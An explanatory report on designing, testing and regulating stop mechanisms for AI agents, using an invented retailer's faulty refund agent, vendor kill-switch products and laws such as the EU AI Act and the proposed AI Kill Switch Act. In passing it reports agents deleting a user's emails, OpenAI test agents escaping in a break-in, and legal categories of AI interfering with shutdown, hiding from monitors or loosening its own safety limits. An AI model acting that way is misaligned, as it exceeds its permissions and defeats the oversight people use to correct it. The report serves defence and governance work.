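Some completed actions can only be offset by a compensating action, a new action that makes up for the earlier one, such as an email correcting a false promise. This rarely restores things exactly. If the agent has paid a customer twice, the retailer can ask for the money back or offer to deduct it from a future order, but the customer may refuse. Perez gives the example of an agent that sells an investor's holdings before the investor can read the confirmations. Reversing those trades is slow and costly, and may be only partly possible.

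Related actions should be reversed together. If staff cancel a refund but forget the email about it, the customer will expect money that isn't coming. Bengio and colleagues report that Google Cloud recommends "agent undo stacks", which bundle actions so that people can reverse them together. For the retailer, one bundle could contain the refund, the change to the stock records and the email.

Staff should write a compensating action for each tool before the agent goes live. If a tool has no good compensating action, the retailer can delay its effects or require approval. Holding outgoing emails for ten minutes would let staff delete many misleading ones before customers saw them, and few customers would mind the wait.

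The faulty agent shouldn't carry out the repairs. A repair program can also make many mistakes quickly, so staff should try it on a few cases and check the results with the payment service before running it on hundreds.

Bengio and colleagues assign responsibility for this work to whoever controls the environment where the agent acts, which may be the operator, the platform provider or both. The retailer should settle in its contract with the payment service who is responsible, including who can cancel a batch, so that nobody has to work this out during a fault.

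### What a slow stop costs

Stop time is the time from the first harmful action to the last one that still gets through. It has four parts:

stop time = detection + decision + propagation + leftover access

Propagation is the time the order takes to reach everything it should stop. Leftover access is how long old tokens or stored permissions still work.

A much larger, invented American retailer has a fault that issues 40 wrong refunds a minute, each worth $60. Every minute therefore costs $2,400. Staff take 6 minutes to notice and 4 to decide, the order takes half a minute to spread, and the agent's tokens work for another 15 minutes:

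6 + 4 + 0.5 + 15 = 25.5 minutes

25.5 × $2,400 = $61,200

The tokens alone account for $36,000, more than detection and decision together. If the payment service checks for revocation on every call, the last 15 minutes disappear:

10.5 × $2,400 = $25,200

Most of the remaining loss comes from waiting for people. Suppose the retailer keeps the revocation check and adds an automatic trigger that detects the fault and completes the stop within 1.5 minutes:

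1.5 × $2,400 = $3,600

A program without a language model can trigger the stop when it detects two refunds for the same item, or a refund rate several times higher than usual. It would miss subtler faults, such as refusals that depend on a customer's postcode, so staff still need a manual stop.

These sums hold if the fault continues at a steady rate, the retailer recovers none of the money, and every token has its full 15 minutes left. If many helpers have tokens of different ages, the average time left is nearer 7.5 minutes, and leftover access costs about $18,000.

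A faster switch may make little difference. Eliminating the half-minute propagation delay would save only $1,200 in this example, so an operator should measure all four parts before paying for an "instant" stop.

Operators can also calculate the stop time from the largest loss they will accept. If the American retailer's limit is $5,000, its total stop time can be no more than about two minutes. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm could alone cost this retailer $72,000, so each operator should set a deadline based on how quickly its own agent can do damage.

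### Requirements and their tests

An operator can test most of the requirements for a reliable stop. The table lists the requirements for the kitchen retailer, which should run the tests with a payment account that can't move real money.

| Requirement | What it means | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Independence from the model | The stop works whatever the model writes, and the agent can't change it | Use a test agent that ignores stop messages, keeps requesting refunds and tries to alter the gateway's settings |
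| Adjustable scope | Staff can stop one request, one case, one agent or the whole account | Stop each in turn and check that everything outside it still works |
| Coverage of subagents | The stop reaches every helper and scheduled task | Have a helper start another helper and schedule a task for an hour later, then stop the job and watch for two hours |
| Bounded stop time | The last faulty action gets through before a set limit | Create fake faulty refunds at a busy time and record when the payment service accepts the last one |
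| Safe state | Nothing harmful continues, and staff know how far each case has got | Stop at random moments, including between a refund and its email, and have staff list every case without asking the agent |
| Restricted authority | Only authorised people can order a stop, and one of them is always available | Email a forged order to the agent, then ask the night shift to carry out a real stop |
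| Drills | Staff can use the stop under pressure | Hold an unannounced drill led by someone who didn't build it |

Published guidance agrees most on making the stop independent of the agent. Bengio and colleagues want stop controls to run outside the agent's reasoning, with system-level privileges. They cite a Singaporean government case study of OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails. The study recommends running kill switches on a separate system that the agent can't alter.

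Subagents are harder to stop because the operator may not know how many exist. The gateway can require every call to carry its job's identifier, and each subagent can pass that identifier to any subagent it starts. The operator can then stop them all by blocking the identifier. This fails if a subagent can obtain separate credentials, so the gateway should reject any call without a valid job identifier.

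The retailer should judge stop time by the slowest drill rather than the average. Even if 20 drills all finish within the limit, the true failure rate could be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence.

Reaching a safe state may require more than stopping the agent. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Stopping the agent doesn't restart the plants, which take several days to regain capacity. The operator of such an agent would need a backup supply as well as a way to stop it.

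### What published practice covers

The Singapore report is a useful checklist, but it mostly collects what companies and governments have written about their own practices and doesn't test whether their stops work. The same caution applies to the products that companies now sell as kill switches, though their documentation at least makes clear what they are supposed to block.

MuleSoft, which sells software that connects business systems, explains how to use its Agent Kill Switch in *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*. The switch blocks an agent's identity at a model proxy, a gateway between the agent and the model. At the retailer, it would end the loop at the agent's next request to the model, but the harness could still carry out tool calls it had already received, and the payment service would still make the payments in its queue.

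The instructions for MuleSoft's kill switch describe how to block an agent's whole identity, but not a single request. According to the instructions, administrators apply the switch to each proxy separately, so a proxy they forget stays open. The feature works only with gateways that customers manage themselves. MuleSoft claims more in a marketing blog post. It says that customers can stop anything from a single request to a whole account, that the block applies at every model proxy simultaneously, and that other agents will refuse the blocked agent's requests.

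The blog post also says that one click returns the agent to its exact state before the freeze, "without manual data repair". One click may restore the agent, but the workflow will still need repair if the agent has refunded customers twice. MuleSoft's better argument is that people hesitate less to use a stop that is easy to undo. A manager who expects to lose only a few seconds to a false alarm is more likely to act on a suspicion.

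The built-in checks in MuleSoft's detection feature cover leaks of personal data, agents that gain excessive privileges, and hidden instructions in text that an agent reads. Duplicate refunds fit none of these, so the American retailer would have to write its own rule. By default, the system also waits an hour before it repeats an alert about the same agent and problem. If the retailer's staff missed the first alert, the company would pay out $144,000 before the second arrived. Administrators can reduce the wait to one minute.

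MuleSoft's system quarantines an agent only after a person has reviewed the case. This protects customers from automatic false stops, but how long the decision takes depends entirely on staff.

ServiceNow, which sells software for managing business processes, demonstrated an AI kill switch at its conference in May. Some customers said they couldn't wait for its release, so the company published a list of interim controls. Anyone handling a case can cancel the agent's run from a menu beside it, without administrator rights. If the run is stuck, an administrator can end the underlying job or cancel the agent's plan in a database table. To prevent another run, an administrator has to deactivate the trigger or switch the agent off.

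These controls are sensible, but a single off switch can mislead people because a complete stop takes at least two actions. Switching the agent off only prevents new runs, and cancelling a run doesn't prevent the next one. ServiceNow also offers a central console where administrators can pause or disable an agent. A customer that relies on the separate controls should write them down in order and rehearse them, because few people will remember the name of a database table in an emergency.

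Microsoft lets administrators quarantine agents built in Copilot Studio, so users can still see an agent but can't interact with it. This is useful when an agent has broken a company's data rules and staff need time to investigate, which is less urgent than a stream of bad payments.

OpenAI has published more than most companies about how quickly a stop takes effect. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the 35-second halt as part of wider safeguards for research and deployment. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) adds that work now stops automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For that one clearly defined danger, the automatic stop could remove most of the time spent deciding whether to act.

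The 35 seconds apply to the model's output in OpenAI's research, not to a customer's workflow. Even in that research, a tool call that has already been sent may still take effect. The figure also excludes the time for detection and decision, which the 1.5 minutes in the refund example include, so the two aren't comparable.

Few of these products offer much between letting an agent run and stopping it. Bengio and colleagues describe IBM's "containment ladder", which first slows an agent's tool calls, then cuts off its access to sensitive resources, and in critical cases triggers an irreversible kill switch. The first two steps would suit the kitchen retailer well. It has little use for the last, because the agent's saved state helps staff see which customers are still waiting for an answer.

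### False stops

A stop that is easy to use will sometimes interrupt an agent that is working properly. At the kitchen retailer, which handles 2,000 cases a day, a ten-minute false stop would delay about 14 complaints, which is acceptable if the stop also helps catch real faults early. A false stop could do much more harm if the agent were managing a hospital's beds or a power grid, so operators of such systems need a person or a simpler program that can take over immediately.

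The American retailer can estimate how many false stops its automatic trigger is worth. In a real incident, the trigger reduces the loss from $25,200 to $3,600, which saves $21,600. Suppose each false stop costs $500 in delayed orders and staff time:

$21,600 ÷ $500 ≈ 43

The trigger pays for itself if it causes fewer than about 43 false stops for each real incident. A rule that looks for two refunds on one item could easily stay below that limit. The monitor considered earlier for the kitchen retailer probably could not, because it had more than 120 false alarms for each real one.

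This sum leaves out how staff react to false stops. If the trigger halts the agent every afternoon for no good reason, staff will begin to restart it without checking, or somebody will disable the trigger. The retailer should count false stops and adjust the rule before that happens.

### Misuse of the switch

A stop button is also a target for attackers. A competitor, extortionist or disgruntled employee could use it to shut down the retailer's customer service in the week before Christmas. If an unusual number of complaints triggers the stop automatically, someone without access to the control page could set it off by sending hundreds of fake ones.

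If the switch can only stop agents, an attacker who takes control of it can interrupt the business but can't issue refunds or read customers' records. Automatic triggers should stop only as much as is needed to contain the problem. A flood of fake complaints might then pause refunds on new complaints while the agent continues with the others.

Strict access rules can also prevent the person who notices a problem from stopping the agent. Perez imagines an agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child without an account. The child sees the danger but can't stop the agent. At the retailer, a junior member of the support team may be the first to notice duplicate refunds.

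The retailer could let anyone on the support team pause the refund agent, but let only shift managers stop every agent on the account. California's rules for oil refineries similarly let any employee recommend a shutdown because of a safety hazard and let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one, according to Perez. Pausing the refund agent is much less dangerous than shutting down a refinery, so the support team can reasonably be allowed to do it themselves as well as recommend it.

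Restarting should be harder than stopping. One person should be enough to halt refunds, because a mistaken halt mostly causes delays. The retailer should require two people to approve a restart, because a mistaken restart can send out more money that the retailer won't get back. The retailer also shouldn't criticize anyone who halts refunds over an honest false alarm, or the next person to notice a duplicate refund may wait before halting them.

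## What laws and standards require

No law specifically about AI requires the kitchen retailer to build such a stop. Britain had no binding AI statute as of July 2026, according to Perez. The European Union's AI Act could apply if the retailer sold to customers in the EU, but it requires a stop only for high-risk systems, and that requirement is not yet in force.

### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

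The Act calls an operator a "deployer" and the seller of the finished AI system a "provider". The provider may rent the underlying model from Anthropic or OpenAI. A bank that builds its own agent is both provider and deployer.

Article 14 concerns the people who oversee a high-risk system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the seller must supply the system in a form that enables them, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

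- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- stay alert to their own tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The seller can build these measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out.

The European Commission's *Article 26* summarises deployers' own duties as following the seller's instructions, assigning competent people to oversee the system and monitoring how it runs. Article 26(5) requires deployers to suspend use and inform the seller and the national authority if they have reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed.

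Perez objects that the seller writes those instructions and that the Act gives deployers no independent way to find the risks. A bank whose loan agent disfavours applicants from one postcode might never find a reason to suspend it unless the bank ran tests like the retailer's counterfactual reruns.

High-risk systems must also record events automatically, and *Article 26* requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act does not mention reasoning traces here, so a good action log would probably be enough.

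### When the duties apply, and to which agents

Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU delayed them because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the standards will set out how companies can comply, so there is not yet an official description of what an adequate stop button does.

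A system already in use before the relevant date is exempt from the duties unless its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Agents change often, so many operators will have to decide whether a new model or set of tools counts as a significant change.

The Act has no separate rules for agents. The definition of an AI system in Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* includes systems with "varying levels of autonomy", which covers agents. Whether an agent is high-risk depends on what people use it for. The retailer's refund agent probably isn't high-risk, even though it can pay out a lot of money by mistake. It would be if it also assessed customers' creditworthiness to decide who could pay for an oven in instalments.

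The AI Act exempts purely personal use from the deployer's duties, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Someone who connects an agent to a private inbox therefore has no legal duty to be able to stop it.

### What the Act leaves open

The Act does not define "safe state", so Article 14 does not settle whether the instalment agent is in one if it stops after approving a loan but before sending the contract. The duty to make output interpretable is also loose, because it takes account of the interpretation tools "available". A seller whose model provider releases only reasoning summaries could argue that summaries are all it can offer.

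No public authority can press the stop button or order anyone else to press it. National authorities can require a company to correct, withdraw or recall a dangerous system, but the company may have up to 15 working days to do so. The Act specifies who must notify whom, but Perez points out that it doesn't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped running.

The duty to act can also fall on a company less able to stop the system. If a bank puts its own name on another company's loan agent, or modifies it substantially, the bank generally becomes its provider in law. The original seller must still give "reasonably expected technical access", but the Act ties this mainly to proving compliance, not to emergencies. The bank should therefore include emergency help in its contract with the seller.

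The European Commission can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, the type that many agents run on. Such an order could cut off every agent built on the model, including those that work well. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Forty instruments, seven binding requirements

Perez searched forty instruments, including laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies, for provisions on stopping AI. Seven contain a binding requirement, and only three of those apply to a system in operation: the EU AI Act, one Korean law and one Vietnamese law.

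In Korea, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Developers, providers and users must comply unless they have good cause not to. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident. It also lets state agencies require a suspension or recall when necessary.

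The other four laws act on a service or on somebody's use of it:

- China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to stop producing and transmitting illegal content, and let regulators suspend a service.
- China's 2026 rules on human-like AI require companies to limit or stop a service that has a major security threat, and to keep the records.
- Korea's newer AI law lets a minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation.
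- California's AI Transparency Act requires a company to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the labelling of AI-generated content.

The figure of seven out of forty understates how much the law requires, because Perez counts 13 similar American statutes on companion chatbots separately and includes company policies and voluntary standards, which could hardly contain binding legal duties. If the 13 statutes count as one, seven of the survey's 16 national and regional entries have a binding requirement. The more serious problem is that none of these requirements provides for a halt at several places at once, which a workflow like the retailer's needs.

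Voluntary standards mention stopping a system but don't require it. The risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute, calls for mechanisms to disengage or deactivate a system that isn't performing as intended. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 suggests a rollback plan, but only in its guidance. Microsoft's internal standard is more practical because it tells developers to describe how long a rollback or a switched-off feature takes to reach every endpoint. Operators could ask their suppliers for that figure.

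### The AI Kill Switch Act and American state laws

The United States has no federal law on stopping a running AI system. When the government wanted to cut off foreign access to Fable 5 in June 2026, it used export controls. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, would require large AI companies to maintain the technical ability to:

1. stop a model from producing output
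2. end users' access to it
3. suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk
4. shut the system down

The bill covers companies that offer others an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The retailer would have no duties under the bill.

After a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. It could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but that request would not suspend the order. Disobeying the order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

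Covered incidents include unintended behaviour that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitor, and "loss of control" are also covered, even if they cause no damage. An agent that loosened its own safety restrictions without permission, even on one customer's machine, might qualify as loss of control.

In another respect, the definition may be too narrow. The sponsors introduced the bill in light of the Hugging Face break-in, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). But the bill excludes anything that happens in structured testing, and OpenAI's agents were being tested. A court might rule that the exclusion ended when the agents escaped, but the drafters could easily have settled this in the text.

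Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. In early October, Perez listed it as referred to a House subcommittee but not enacted, with Moran as its only cosponsor.

State laws on frontier AI mostly require companies to report. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers to report critical safety incidents. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The ordinary deadline is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, and both states require disclosure within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Neither law gives the office that receives the report the power to stop the model.

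### Does a reasoning trace count as an explanation?

Neither the AI Act nor EU data-protection law treats a reasoning trace as an adequate explanation by itself. When a deployer uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects someone, Article 86 of the AI Act entitles that person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*). Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes exceptions, including safety components in road traffic and in water and energy supply.

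The postponement covers the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, though not Article 86 itself. People may therefore have to wait until December 2027 to rely on the right.

Suppose the instalment agent refuses a customer, and its trace gives a short employment history as the reason. If reruns show that the customer's postcode roughly doubles the chance of refusal, the trace has left out what is arguably a main element of the decision. Sending the customer this trace would mislead them, however clear it was. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively, but this customer would waste the challenge on proving a longer employment history.

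The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, gives people a similar right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. AlgoSoc describes a long dispute over whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, and thinks opinion has shifted towards yes. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed that people have a right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a customer who could not get a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It suggested that a company could explain how far different personal data would have changed the result.

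A counterfactual rerun produces almost exactly that information, so it is a better basis for a legal explanation than the trace. However, the ruling concerned a credit score, and courts have not yet decided how it applies to an agent that may decide the same case differently on two runs.

### Should the law require a stop?

Perez argues that the law should require every company that controls part of an agent's workflow to maintain a way of stopping it. When agentic systems in the incident study could not be stopped, the technology to stop them was usually missing, and a legal power to stop them would have been useless without it.

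Voluntary cooperation is also fragile when several companies share control. After the Conficker computer worm began spreading in 2008, security companies and internet registries worked together to contain it. One participant recalled that the group couldn't force members to do anything, "because they'd quit". Similarly, the retailer's payment service has little reason to build an instant hold on queued refunds for one customer's benefit unless the law requires it.

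The EU's own delay supports the argument that such duties are premature, since companies can't reliably meet a requirement whose standards don't exist. Bengio and colleagues also report that practices for managing agents vary considerably in maturity, and that systems of several agents are still a matter of research. A law that requires a stop button now might produce one that halts the model while the payments continue.

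This argument is strong against prescribing a particular design but much weaker against requiring a result, such as passing a drill in which no faulty payment gets through after a set time. Bengio and colleagues themselves say that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and that companies need stronger incentives to use them.

The danger of abuse comes mainly from giving governments the power to order a stop. An official could order one on weak evidence or to punish a company, leaving customers without a service they depend on. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises the same concern about business continuity. Perez notes that the American bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for resuming service. Perez's proposal would require each order to include reasons, limit disruption to other users,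 expire unless the government showed a fresh need, and be open to prompt review. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to maintain a minimum service without the AI.

Legislators could require companies to maintain and test a way to stop their agents without giving the government power to use it. That would avoid most of the risk of government abuse, but it would leave the decision with companies that may lose money by stopping their agents. A government emergency power is therefore most justified where the harm falls on outsiders and the company can't or won't act in time.
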